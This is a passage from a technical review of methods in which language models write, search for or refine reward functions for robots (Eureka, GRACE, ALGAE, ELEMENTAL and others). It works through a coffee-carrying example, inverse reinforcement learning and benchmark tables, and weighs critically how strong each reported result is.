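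On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Removing the log in step 4, so that the feedback contained only fitness scores, lowered the average normalised score by 28.6% on the tasks where Ma and colleagues tested this.

The fitness function can be hard to write. For spinning a pen, a few lines of code can count the turns. For the coffee robot, the function would have to specify how long a detour the person will accept to protect the laptop, which is what the robot is supposed to learn. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic log with people's written comments on the behaviour. A humanoid trained this way ran slightly slower than one trained on the best-scoring reward, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it, so the fitness score had not captured what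 they wanted from a running robot.

### How well the successors do

Eureka continues only from the best program of each round. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the programs in a search tree, so the language model can return to an earlier one. The model can change a program's structure, adjust only its weights, or borrow parts from other high-scoring programs. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reward into named modules and carries the successful ones from round to round. Liu, Wang and colleagues also re-ran the two older methods on 17 tasks with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

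| Method | Average on 7 locomotion tasks | Average on 10 manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 0.66 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 0.65 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 0.71 |

In the locomotion column, 0 means performance equal to training on the fitness score alone and 1 means performance equal to training on a human-written reward, so all three methods do much better than the human designers. The manipulation column averages scores that have a maximum of 1 and vary widely between tasks. Eureka scores 0.99 at opening a bottle but 0.12 at stacking blocks, where even MLREF scores only 0.31. All three methods still need a fitness function.

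Style is harder to score. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) tested reward-writing methods on particular gaits, such as a canter or a sideways crab-crawl, and measured mainly whether the robot's feet touched the ground in the right pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reward code for every method. Eureka scored 80% on a trot but about 1% on a canter and 2% on the crab-crawl. ROOT's own method, which also uses a video model to describe what looks wrong with the trained robot's movement, scored 87%, 71% and 48% on the same gaits. Text2Reward, an older reward-writing method, beat ROOT on the crab-crawl with 65%. People preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of the other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest lead.

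Most of ROOT's success comes from the video model and the record of earlier attempts. On three of the gaits, the full system averaged 51% accuracy, compared with 11% without the record and 2% without the record or the video model. With only training statistics to work from, a capable language model failed almost completely at behaviour that a person could recognise at a glance.

### GRACE: searching for a program that fits the demonstrations

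None of these methods learns from a person's demonstrations. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses a language model to search for a complete reward program that explains what the expert did, with no separate step for fitting weights.

The language model starts with a sample of the expert's trajectories and some from an agent acting at random. It writes an initial set of programs, each of which should give high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. GRACE scores a program $r$ by

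$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in S_e}[\log D_r(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\in S_n}[\log(1-D_r(s))],\qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $S_e$ contains the expert's states, $S_n$ contains the negative examples, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action. $D_r(s)$ is the program's implied probability that a state came from the expert. If $\pi$ is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives a probability of 0.94 and a reward of -2 gives 0.21. Sapora and colleagues call $f$ the fitness. It requires only demonstrations and negative examples, whereas Eureka's fitness function requires a measure of task success.

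Better-scoring programs are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The language model receives each parent's code, some of the states the parent misjudged and the values it gave them, and writes a corrected version. The best 20 programs survive, and the search runs for up to 100 generations. GRACE can then train a policy using the best program as the reward, add that policy's trajectories to the negative examples, and search again.

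This last step would be important for the coffee robot. Almost any sensible reward would score a person's demonstrations above random movements, including one that ignores the laptop. A robot trained on that reward would take path A. Once A's states were added to the negative examples, the program would score badly until it gave B a higher reward than A.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". They mainly compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a neural-network reward. GRACE had eight expert trajectories per level, compared with 2,000 for GAIL. They also trained a third agent on the true reward, which only signals success.

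| BabyAI task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task setting | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Training with GRACE's reward sometimes works better than training with the true reward, because GRACE's programs give partial reward for progress, such as getting closer to the target. The code is also readable. In one published example, an early program gave the full reward for standing next to the target object, and a later version required the agent to face it.

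Sapora and colleagues also tested four simulated walking and running robots. On the four-legged Ant, GRACE with GPT-4o earned an average return of 5,707, compared with 6,239 for the true reward and 5,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. On Humanoid, which has many more state variables, GAIL earned 6,521 and GRACE earned 5,809. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning over long arrays of numbers. GRACE also made about 2,000 calls to the language model per robot.

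GRACE's mistakes resemble those in the coffee example. For the two-door task, it often proposed rewards that ignored the order of the doors. For the ball-swapping task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed. The demonstrations were consistent with these rewards, and the language model's common sense didn't rule them out. According to Sapora and colleagues, such cases are easy to fix by adding a negative example that shows the error.

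### Do the weights need a step of their own?

One reason to fit weights to demonstrations is that people leave preferences unsaid. Kwon and colleagues give the example of someone deciding what share of a pot of money to accept. Few people could state a threshold of 32.4%, but anyone can accept or reject a particular offer. Similarly, few coffee drinkers would say that one unit of path length is worth one unit of closeness, though the path they choose shows it.

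That is a good reason to collect examples, but it leaves open which kind of model should process them. GPT-3 did about as well as a small trained model when both had ten labelled offers. With one labelled offer and a sentence of explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the trained model, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. GRACE also learns from examples. Unstated preferences are therefore much less of a problem for a language model that also sees demonstrations than for a system that receives only an instruction.

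Another argument is that trade-offs are numerical, and language models are better at proposing ideas than at tuning numbers. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model therefore writes the components of the reward, and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. It tests some values in simulation, builds a statistical model of the results and uses that model to choose the next values to try. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) takes the opposite approach. People fix the components, and a language model adjusts the weights over five rounds after reading statistics about the trained agent.

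Liu and colleagues tested this directly with MLREF, whose weights normally combine the language model's suggestions with a measure of how closely each module's reward tracked the robot's performance during training. When the language model set the weights alone, average performance on three tasks fell to 63.9% of the full system's. Most of that drop came from block stacking, where the score fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Performance on the other two tasks was 94% and 84% of the full system's. The full system's block-stacking score also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. These results are decent evidence that weights set by a language model alone can fail badly on a hard task, but they only weakly suggest that this usually happens.

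In both MLREF and Yang and colleagues' system, the optimiser tunes the weights to a task score. Neither project tested whether the result matches the trade-offs a particular person would make, so they support using a numerical method to set the weights but don't show that demonstrations are the right data for it.

Another objection is that nobody checks the written weights against behaviour. Suppose the language model writes (-5, -2) for the coffee robot, which makes A the best path. Under the maximum-entropy model, the person would then choose A 58% of the time, B 39% and C 3%, but the person chose A only once in ten. The demonstrated counts minus the expected counts are +0.24 for length and -0.40 for closeness. IRL would therefore make the penalty on length smaller and the penalty on closeness larger, but a robot that simply uses the written weights misses this correction.

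This complaint applies to a reward that is written once and never revised. Eureka, ROOT and GRACE all revise their rewards based on results, but they measure those results against different standards. Eureka uses a score that somebody had to define. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) removes that requirement by having language models invent the measures of success and judge the candidates, and reports better policies than Eureka's. But such a judge can be wrong about behaviour and has no access to preferences the person never stated. In the ROOT experiments, a panel of video models gave one robot's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, although the trot scored 0% on the measure based on the robot's actual movements.

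GRACE compares its programs with demonstrations, so a separate weighting step isn't the only way to do this. It can also add features during the search, while IRL can only weight the features it is given. But GRACE's corrections are less precise. IRL calculates which way to adjust every weight, and with a linear reward and actions with predictable outcomes, it can't get stuck on suboptimal weights. GRACE's language model has to infer which line of code to change from a few misjudged states, with no guarantee of finding the best program.

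It is hard to tell from the published tests whether that matters in practice. BabyAI tasks are scored as success or failure, and the same program supplied all the expert demonstrations. None of the experiments had two demonstrators who weighted the same features differently, such as one who would take path C to protect the laptop and another who would accept path B. For a robot with a few known features and a new user, fitting the weights separately looks like the safer choice, mostly because it takes little computation and its errors are easy to trace. GRACE's approach is more useful when it is unclear which features belong on the list.

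### The age of the models

Most published comparisons use GPT-4o, released in 2024, or an older model. GRACE used GPT-4o for its BabyAI results, Eureka and Language to Rewards used GPT-4, and Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3. The choice of model can matter more than how the weights are set. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o, MLREF's average performance on the same three tasks fell to 40.9% of the original, a bigger loss than from letting the language model set the weights. The score for opening a bottle dropped from 0.99 to 0.04. GRACE was less sensitive to the choice of model, and did slightly better on three of its four simulated robots with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, than with GPT-4o.

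The MLREF and ROOT experiments used newer models, but neither compared written weights with weights fitted to a person's demonstrations. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that general-purpose models could control simulated robots directly. Such models may also be much better than GPT-4o at choosing reward weights, so we don't know how large the gap between written and fitted weights is today. Better models could close the part of the gap that comes from poor arithmetic, but they would still need some evidence, in words or behaviour, of whether this person would rather wait for the coffee or risk the laptop.

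## How can a language model find a feature the robot is missing?

Fitting weights to demonstrations only helps if the robot has the right features. Suppose the coffee robot starts with path length as its only feature. Maximum-entropy IRL, fitted to the same ten demonstrations as before, gives length a weight of about -0.28. The fitted model gives A a probability of 0.38 and B only 0.34, although the person took B eight times out of ten. Its average log-likelihood is -1.092, hardly better than the -1.099 from treating all three paths as equally likely. Because the weight is negative, the robot takes the shortest path, A, which goes straight over the keyboard.

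Changing the weight on length would not lead the robot to prefer B, because B is neither the shortest path nor the longest. The robot needs another feature. In the feature-trace method of Bobu and colleagues, a person teaches the robot that feature by moving its arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends this approach by letting people move the objects as well. ALGAE, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets the feature from a language model instead, and the person supplies only demonstrations.

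### Splitting the problem in two

Ideally the robot would find the features $\phi$ and the weights $\theta$ together, as the most probable pair given the demonstrations $\mathcal D$:

$$(\theta^*,\phi^*)=\arg\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\;p(\phi,\theta\mid\mathcal D).$$

A computer can search for weights by following a gradient. But $\phi$ could be any function of the state that somebody might write, and no gradient leads from "length" to "closeness to the laptop". Peng and colleagues therefore alternate between the two. In round $k$ they hold the weights fixed and look for a better list of features, then hold the features fixed and refit the weights:

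$$\phi^{k+1}=\arg\max_{\phi}\;p(\phi\mid\theta^k,\mathcal D),\qquad \theta^{k+1}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;p(\mathcal D\mid\theta,\phi^{k+1}).$$

If all weights are equally plausible beforehand, the formula on the right is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. Nobody knows how to calculate the formula on the left, so Peng and colleagues ask a language model instead and treat its answer as a sample from that distribution. Each answer adds one feature to the list.

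The fit to the demonstrations doesn't help in judging these answers, because adding a feature can't make the best fit worse (its weight could always be zero), and in a small example almost any feature makes the fit perfect. Suppose there is an apple on the desk, and closeness to it is 0.3 on path A, 0.1 on B and 0.6 on C. Weights of about +1.9 on length and -6.5 on closeness to the apple reproduce the demonstrated frequencies exactly, just as the laptop feature does. Two weights can reproduce any set of frequencies over three paths, unless one feature is a linear function of the other. The robot would take B because these weights reward long paths and penalise closeness to the apple. Choosing the laptop over the apple therefore takes something other than the fit, and ALGAE uses the language model's common sense.

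### One round, with coffee

As Peng and colleagues set out the algorithm, the robot begins with a single feature, distance to the goal. Path length can play that part here. The robot fits its one weight, plans the trajectory that scores highest, which is A, and draws one of the demonstrations at random, most likely a B. It then checks whether the two are close enough to stop:

$$\|\phi^*(\tau_{\theta^k})-\phi^*(\tau_H)\|<\epsilon.$$

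Here $\tau_{\theta^k}$ is the planned trajectory, $\tau_H$ is the demonstration and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The check uses the true features $\phi^*$, which Peng and colleagues have in their simulations but a robot in somebody's home would not have. A and B differ by 0.4 in length and 0.8 in closeness to the laptop, a distance of about 0.89, so the robot continues if $\epsilon$ is smaller than that. The result also depends on which demonstration is drawn, because one time in ten it would be the stray A, and the robot would stop with the laptop feature still missing.

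Next, the language model receives both trajectories with a description of the task and the scene, and outputs the one feature most likely to explain the difference. Suppose the output is "distance from the gripper to the laptop". Another query turns this into code, which in this case needs only a few lines to compute the horizontal distance between the gripper and the laptop in each state and add up the results. A feature that measures closeness would work just as well, since IRL sets the sign of the weight.

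The robot then has to refit the old weight along with the new one. When length was the only feature, the person seemed to accept detours for no reason, so the fitted weight on length was only -0.28. If the robot kept that weight fixed and fitted only the new one, closeness to the laptop would get a weight of about -1.1, and the wide detour C would score slightly higher than B. When the robot refits both, closeness accounts for the detours, both weights settle at about -5.2, and the robot plans B. If it then samples B for the comparison, the distance is zero and the loop ends.

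### Why show the model a wrong trajectory?

Peng and colleagues argue that a language model asked what feature is missing can interpret a trajectory more easily than the current reward weights. A weight of -0.28 on length has an arbitrary scale, and its effect depends on which paths are available. A planned trajectory already shows the combined effect of the weights and the available paths. It might carry a cup of coffee over a keyboard, for example, and a model trained on human writing has plenty of relevant knowledge for interpreting that.

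Comparing that trajectory with a demonstration narrows the question further. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of how people explain things to one another, describes explanations as answers to "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what someone expected to happen. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that this kind of question is often easier to answer than "Why P?" because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) summarises his argument, the answer requires only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

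The question "Why B?" has many possible answers, because path B keeps the cup upright, stays above the table, ends at the right person and has a bend in it. Asking "Why B rather than A?" rules out everything the two paths share, such as the upright cup and the destination. The remaining differences are that B is longer, bends more, stays well away from the laptop and passes a little further from the apple. Length is already on the list of features, and it counts against B. Of the other differences, anyone who knows that spilled coffee can damage a laptop can pick distance from the laptop as the likely reason.

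The wrong trajectory is also informative because it is the robot's best attempt under its current reward. It tends to match the demonstration on whatever the robot has already learned, so the differences point to what it still has to learn. A random trajectory would differ from the demonstration in dozens of ways, most of them uninformative.

The contrast sometimes has more than one explanation. When the person sits directly behind the laptop, as in the earlier example, the language model has to guess whether the detour was meant to protect the laptop or the person.

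Later methods use the contrast for other purposes. Hwang and colleagues compare a demonstration with the shortest path to work out what a vague instruction such as "stay away" refers to. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison to infer the person's broader purpose. It gives the language model named measurements, such as distance to an object, whereas ALGAE gives it raw state.

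### How much the prompt gives away

For the robot arm, the raw states in a pair of trajectories come to 4,074 numbers. Peng and colleagues give the language model the code that produced the states so that it can work out which number belongs to which joint or object.

They label the demonstration correct and the robot's trajectory incorrect. They then ask the model to describe what happened in the scene, reason step by step and specify a single feature that code could compute from the robot's position relative to the objects. The feature must differ from those the robot already has, which the prompt lists. They also ask for a confidence between 0 and 1, although the published algorithm doesn't use it.

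Some of the prompt's wording amounts to hints. In the arm experiments, the hidden preference is always one of four: distance from the laptop, height above the table, how upright the cup is, or distance from the person. The scene description lists only two objects, the laptop and the person, and gives the height of the tabletop. It describes the cup as fragile, ceramic and at risk of slipping, and includes a suggestion to consider how the robot's position and orientation might affect bringing coffee. The prompt therefore contains all four answers and few plausible wrong ones. Picking the right one from thousands of numbers still tests the model, but it is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to noticing a feature nobody had thought of.

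Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, object to this tailoring of the prompts to each experiment. They also object that ALGAE receives demonstrations only as text and starts with all but one or two of the true features. Those criticisms seem fair. They also say that ALGAE's tasks last fewer than five steps, which is inaccurate for most of them. The trajectories have 5 states on the physical robot, but 9 in the grid worlds and 21 on the arm.

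### Results in simulation

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o in all their experiments. The simplest used three five-by-five grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a stove, avoiding lava or stopping for water. The grids also contained irrelevant objects, such as a ball. In the harder experiments, a simulated JACO arm with seven joints carried coffee past a laptop and a person.

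In each case one feature was missing. After the robot had learned, Peng and colleagues moved either its goal or the object that mattered, and scored its behaviour in five random test scenes, repeating the whole procedure three times. They compared ALGAE with four alternatives:

- LM-Feature has the language model list every feature it considers relevant from the task description, without a contrast.
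- LM-Reward has it write the weights too.
- Full-State learns a reward directly from the raw state.
- Random picks any trajectory.

Each cell below gives the average normalised reward with a moved goal, then with a moved object.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | LM-Feature | LM-Reward | Full-State | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: stove | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
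| Grid: lava | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Grid: water | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Arm: laptop | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
| Arm: table | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
| Arm: cup orientation | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
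| Arm: human | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

The baseline for these scores is Random's score rather than zero. Full-State beat Random in only four of the fourteen comparisons, so the robot learned almost nothing that carried over to a new scene from a handful of demonstrations without named features. ALGAE was almost perfect in the grids. On the arm with a moved goal, it closed about 84% of the gap between Random and a perfect score when the missing feature was the laptop, but only 45% when it was the human.

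Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE outperforms the comparisons on every feature, but on the "human" feature it effectively tied with LM-Reward. Both scored 0.53 with a moved object. With a moved goal, LM-Reward scored 0.67 to ALGAE's 0.66, a difference much smaller than ALGAE's standard error of 0.12.

The margins for the table and the cup's orientation are also uncertain. ALGAE led the better of the two language-model baselines by 0.08 to 0.17 on these preferences, but the standard errors were as large as 0.16 and there were only three repetitions. The laptop result is much more reliable, with leads of 0.27 and 0.32. So there is strong evidence that ALGAE beats prompting alone in simple grids and on one of the arm's four preferences, but only suggestive evidence for two of the others.

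### What is doing the work?

When Peng and colleagues looked at the rewards that the language model wrote unaided, they found many irrelevant features. Each extra feature could match the demonstrations by accident, as the apple did, which may be why fitting the weights didn't reliably help when the list contained many such features. LM-Feature fits its weights to the demonstrations, while LM-Reward uses weights set by the language model. LM-Feature did better in five of the six grid comparisons, with one tie, but LM-Reward did better in five of the eight arm comparisons, also with one tie. Fitted weights therefore had a consistent advantage only on the grid, the easy setting, so these results don't settle whether demonstrations or a language model should set the weights.

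ALGAE keeps its feature list short by showing the language model a contrast, asking for one feature at a time, and stopping when the behaviour matches. LM-Feature does none of these things, so the comparison can't separate the value of the contrast from the value of adding features slowly and stopping at the right point, particularly since the stopping check had access to the true features. A useful additional baseline, which Peng and colleagues didn't run, would request one feature per round under the same stopping rule but without showing the wrong trajectory. The argument for contrast is convincing in itself, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from it.

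A model newer than GPT-4o would probably help ALGAE by reading the tables of numbers better. It would probably also help competing methods, because it would list fewer irrelevant features on its own.

### Two missing features

If the robot lacks more than one feature, ALGAE prompts the language model for one at a time and leaves the rest for later rounds. For example, the coffee robot might also tilt the cup. In the first round, its trajectory goes over the laptop with the cup tilted, while the demonstration goes around the laptop with the cup level. The language model might name the laptop. After refitting, the robot goes around the laptop but still tilts the cup, so the tilt is now easier to notice.

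Peng and colleagues tested this with the laptop and the cup's orientation both missing on the arm, and with water and a dinosaur missing in one of the grids. Normalised reward rose with each round in both tests. The two prompting baselines didn't improve, since they write their features once and never compare the result with a demonstration. Two missing features is few for a home, however, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when an early answer is wrong and later rounds build on it.

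### Three demonstrations on a real robot

The last experiments used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm and six cameras. A person steered it by remote control to demonstrate three tasks, three times each. The tasks were to approach a watering can from a position where the robot could grip it, to raise the robot's hand to the right height above a plant pot, and to carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. Software identified the objects in the camera images and located them, which gave the language model a description of the room.

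Each trajectory had 5 states of 10 numbers, covering the positions of the robot and its hand and the rotation of its gripper. For the tests, Peng and colleagues moved the watering can, changed the height of the pot or moved the textbook. ALGAE scored higher than LM-Reward and Random, the only methods they compared it with here, and its lead over LM-Reward was larger than in simulation. They attribute the larger lead to clutter, because with an apple, a towel and other things in view, the language model working alone wrote features for the robot's position relative to all of them.

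The team tested each task in only three scenes and limited the robot's possible poses to safe zones in case it had learned a bad reward. This was sensible with a real robot, but it also limited how badly any of the methods could fail. The experiment shows that the loop can run on imperfect camera data with very few demonstrations, but it gives less evidence about how often the loop would go wrong in an ordinary kitchen.

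The watering task is the most interesting of the three because common sense could not have supplied the whole feature. The robot has to keep its hand at the height above the pot that the person demonstrated. A language model may well be able to identify height as relevant to watering plants, but it can only get this person's preferred height from the trajectories. The prompt for Spot helps by including the hint that a feature can measure distance to a point near an object as well as to the object. In this task, the demonstrations help language define the feature, as well as setting its weight.

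### Sums, habits and mistakes that stay

ALGAE's reward is always a weighted sum of features, and some simple preferences don't fit that form. Suppose a person doesn't mind an upright cup passing near the laptop or a cup tilting elsewhere, but strongly objects to a tilted cup near the laptop. Let $n$ be 1 when the cup is near the laptop and $t$ be 1 when it is tilted. The reward $a\,n+b\,t$ must be 0 when the cup is near and upright, so $a=0$, and 0 when it is far and tilted, so $b=0$. The reward is then also 0 when the cup is near and tilted, so it can't penalize the case the person objects to.

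The sum would work if the language model wrote the product $n\times t$ as a single feature. The Spot prompt allows nonlinear features, so the restriction applies only to how the reward combines them. But the arm prompt steers the model towards one object at a time, so the model is unlikely to write such a product. Peng and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards to future work.

They also acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants. Suppose the apple on the desk is wax and the person has just painted it. This person would also mostly take path B, but to keep the hot coffee away from the paint. The language model would almost certainly name the laptop, the fit would be perfect, and the robot would take B and stop looking for a missing feature. Nobody would notice the mistake until someone moved the apple.

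Even then, ALGAE could add the apple but not remove the laptop, because it can only add features to its list. IRL may give a useless feature a small weight, but it may not when there are few demonstrations. In the later tests of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, ALGAE scored a perfect 1.00 when the robot needed one new feature, but between 0.59 and 0.77 when it had to broaden an existing feature or make several kinds of change at once.

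## Does the combination work on complex robots?

In ALGAE, the simulated arm's coffee-carrying trajectory had 21 states, few enough for a language model to read as text. A simulated humanoid that runs for 1,000 time steps produces far more numbers, and most people would struggle to say what separates a good stride from a bad one. ELEMENTAL, which Chen and colleagues built for such robots, therefore shows pictures of the demonstration to a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. The model still names the features and IRL still fits the weights, but both steps had to change.

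### Naming features from pictures

The vision-language model receives the code of the simulated environment, a short description of the task, and images of a demonstration. For running robots, Chen and colleagues overlay successive poses in a single image, shaded to show their order. Overlaid poses of an arm would be hard to tell apart, so for manipulation tasks robotics experts pick four key frames, such as the arm reaching for a cabinet handle and the cabinet standing open.

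The choice of frames can matter. Four frames of the coffee robot might show it starting out, approaching the laptop, moving around it and handing over the cup. Without the third frame, the pictures would fit path A about as well as path B.

The model uses these inputs to write a Python function that takes the state and returns a set of named numbers. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three times. The instructions are the same for every robot, so they don't contain the kind of hints in ALGAE's prompts. They do say that the reward will be a weighted sum and that the features should therefore be expressive. This allows features such as the product of tilt and nearness to the laptop.

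### A trained policy in place of the sum

The maximum-entropy gradient depends on the expected feature counts, which require a sum over all trajectories. For a humanoid that sum is hopeless. Chen and colleagues replace it with a policy $\pi$ trained on the current reward. They let the policy act and average the counts of what it does:

$$\nabla L(\theta)\approx\bar\Phi-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\Phi(\tau)].$$

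ELEMENTAL samples from a policy trained on the current reward and calls this approximate maximum-entropy IRL. Finn and colleagues sampled the same way but corrected the samples with importance weights. Without this correction, ELEMENTAL's estimate is accurate only if the policy takes suboptimal trajectories about as often as the maximum-entropy formula predicts.

The weights start out equal, with absolute values that add up to 1. The procedure then repeats these steps five times:

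1. Train the policy on the current reward for 500 steps, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Estimate the gradient, and divide it by the sum of its absolute entries.
3. Add the result to the weights.
4. Rescale the weights so that their absolute values again add up to 1.

The gradient needs normalising because the language model sets the units of each feature, and a feature with large values would otherwise produce very large steps. Rescaling the weights keeps the reward in a steady range while the policy trains on it. Chen and colleagues justify the rescaling by noting that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change its meaning.

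Scaling all the weights equally doesn't change which path a robot ranks best, but in the maximum-entropy model, the size of the weights reflects how consistently the person chooses. In the coffee example, weights of (-0.5, -0.5) and (-5.2, -5.2) both rank B first, but the model predicts that the person takes B 38% of the time with the first pair and 80% with the second. ELEMENTAL discards this information, and doing so prevents ten identical demonstrations from driving the weights towards infinity.

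A less obvious problem with the fixed step size is that it can keep the weights from settling. Suppose the weights are at (-0.5, -0.5) and the trained policy always takes B. The demonstrations average 1.42 and 0.26, so the gradient is only (0.02, 0.06), which should mean that the weights need little change. But normalising turns it into (0.25, 0.75), and with a learning rate of 1.0, which is ELEMENTAL's setting, the step is as large as all the weights together. The new weights are (-0.25, 0.25), or (-0.5, 0.5) after rescaling. The laptop weight is now positive, so the robot takes A. The next update brings the weights back to (-0.5, -0.5), and the cycle repeats forever.

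A real policy would make these swings smaller, because it keeps some randomness and changes only partly in 500 steps. Chen and colleagues also chose their settings with a grid search, so a rate of 1.0 presumably suited their robots. Still, five large updates are a coarse way to find how someone weighs path length against laptop safety.

Normalisation mostly helped on these tasks. The AllegroHand robot hand scored 22.97 at turning an object when both gradients and weights were normalised, 13.39 without normalised gradients and 0.04 without normalised weights. The humanoid did slightly better without normalised weights, scoring 4.87 compared with 4.70 with both.

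### Revising the features

After the fit, ELEMENTAL gives the vision-language model the average feature values from the demonstrations and from the trained robot, the fitted weights, and the length of the robot's runs. The model can then rescale, rewrite, drop or add features. ALGAE could only add features, one at a time, and used the true features to decide when to stop. ELEMENTAL runs for three rounds, so it doesn't need the true features. But the feedback consists only of numbers computed from the model's own features, which can match even when the robot behaves differently from the demonstrations.

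Chen and colleagues publish two rounds of this for the humanoid, whose task was to run as fast as possible. The model first proposed three features: forward speed divided by ten, uprightness, and alignment with the target direction. In the second round, it stopped dividing speed by ten, stretched the scales of the other two features, and added a feature for the size of the sideways velocity. The results below are converted back to the original units.

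| | Demonstration | Robot, round 1 | Robot, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Length of run (steps) | 1,000 | 691 | 932 |

The revision made the robot faster and its runs longer. The first-round weights were 0.69 on speed, -0.11 on uprightness and -0.20 on alignment. The penalty on uprightness would make sense, even though the robot's runs ended too early, if the fit compares averages per step, because the robot was more upright per step than the demonstrator. Comparing totals over whole runs would have raised the weight, because the robot's total uprightness was lower than the demonstrator's (roughly 680 against 940).

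Although IRL sets the weights, rescaling also let the language model influence the trade-off between features. If IRL fitted the weights exactly, multiplying a feature by ten would make no difference, because its weight would shrink tenfold to compensate. Here the weight on speed fell only from 0.69 to 0.55, so each unit of actual speed earned about eight times as much reward as before.

### Nine tasks against Eureka

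Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks in IsaacGym, a physics simulator. The robots range from a cart balancing a pole to ShadowHand, a humanlike hand that has to turn an object. GPT-4o wrote the features, and each task had five demonstrations. The main comparison was with Eureka, in which the language model writes the whole reward. "IRL alone" fits a reward without the language model's features, and "built-in reward" is the simulator's own. Higher scores are better throughout, and the last two columns give the correlation between the learned reward and the built-in one.

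| Task | IRL alone | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | Built-in reward | Correlation, Eureka | Correlation, ELEMENTAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 28.15 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 260.14 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| BallBalance | 162.06 | 454.18 | 464.40 | 461.90 | -0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadcopter | -1.87 | -0.22 | -0.30 | -0.27 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
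| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Anymal | -2.22 | -4.24 | -0.83 | -0.03 | -0.86 | 0.97 |
| AllegroHand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| ShadowHand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on every task but Quadcopter, by an average of 42.3%. It came close to the built-in reward on most tasks and exceeded it on three. IRL alone learned little, so the combination makes IRL usable on robots where it otherwise fails.

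The 42.3% figure is less reliable. It averages percentage gains, two of which were calculated from negative scores, where percentages mean little. The median gain is about 24%. The average also counts ShadowHand as a 100% gain because Eureka produced no working code for it in six attempts. Without ShadowHand, the average is 35%.

That failure was not typical of Eureka. When Gao and colleagues ran Eureka on ShadowHand, also with GPT-4o, it scored 12.27. The simulator's own reward scored 8.56 in their experiments but only 0.15 in those of Chen and colleagues. The training budget in the ELEMENTAL experiments was probably too small for this hand, so the row is weak evidence about either method. Gao and colleagues also took the best score during training, while Chen and colleagues averaged the last 100 steps, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

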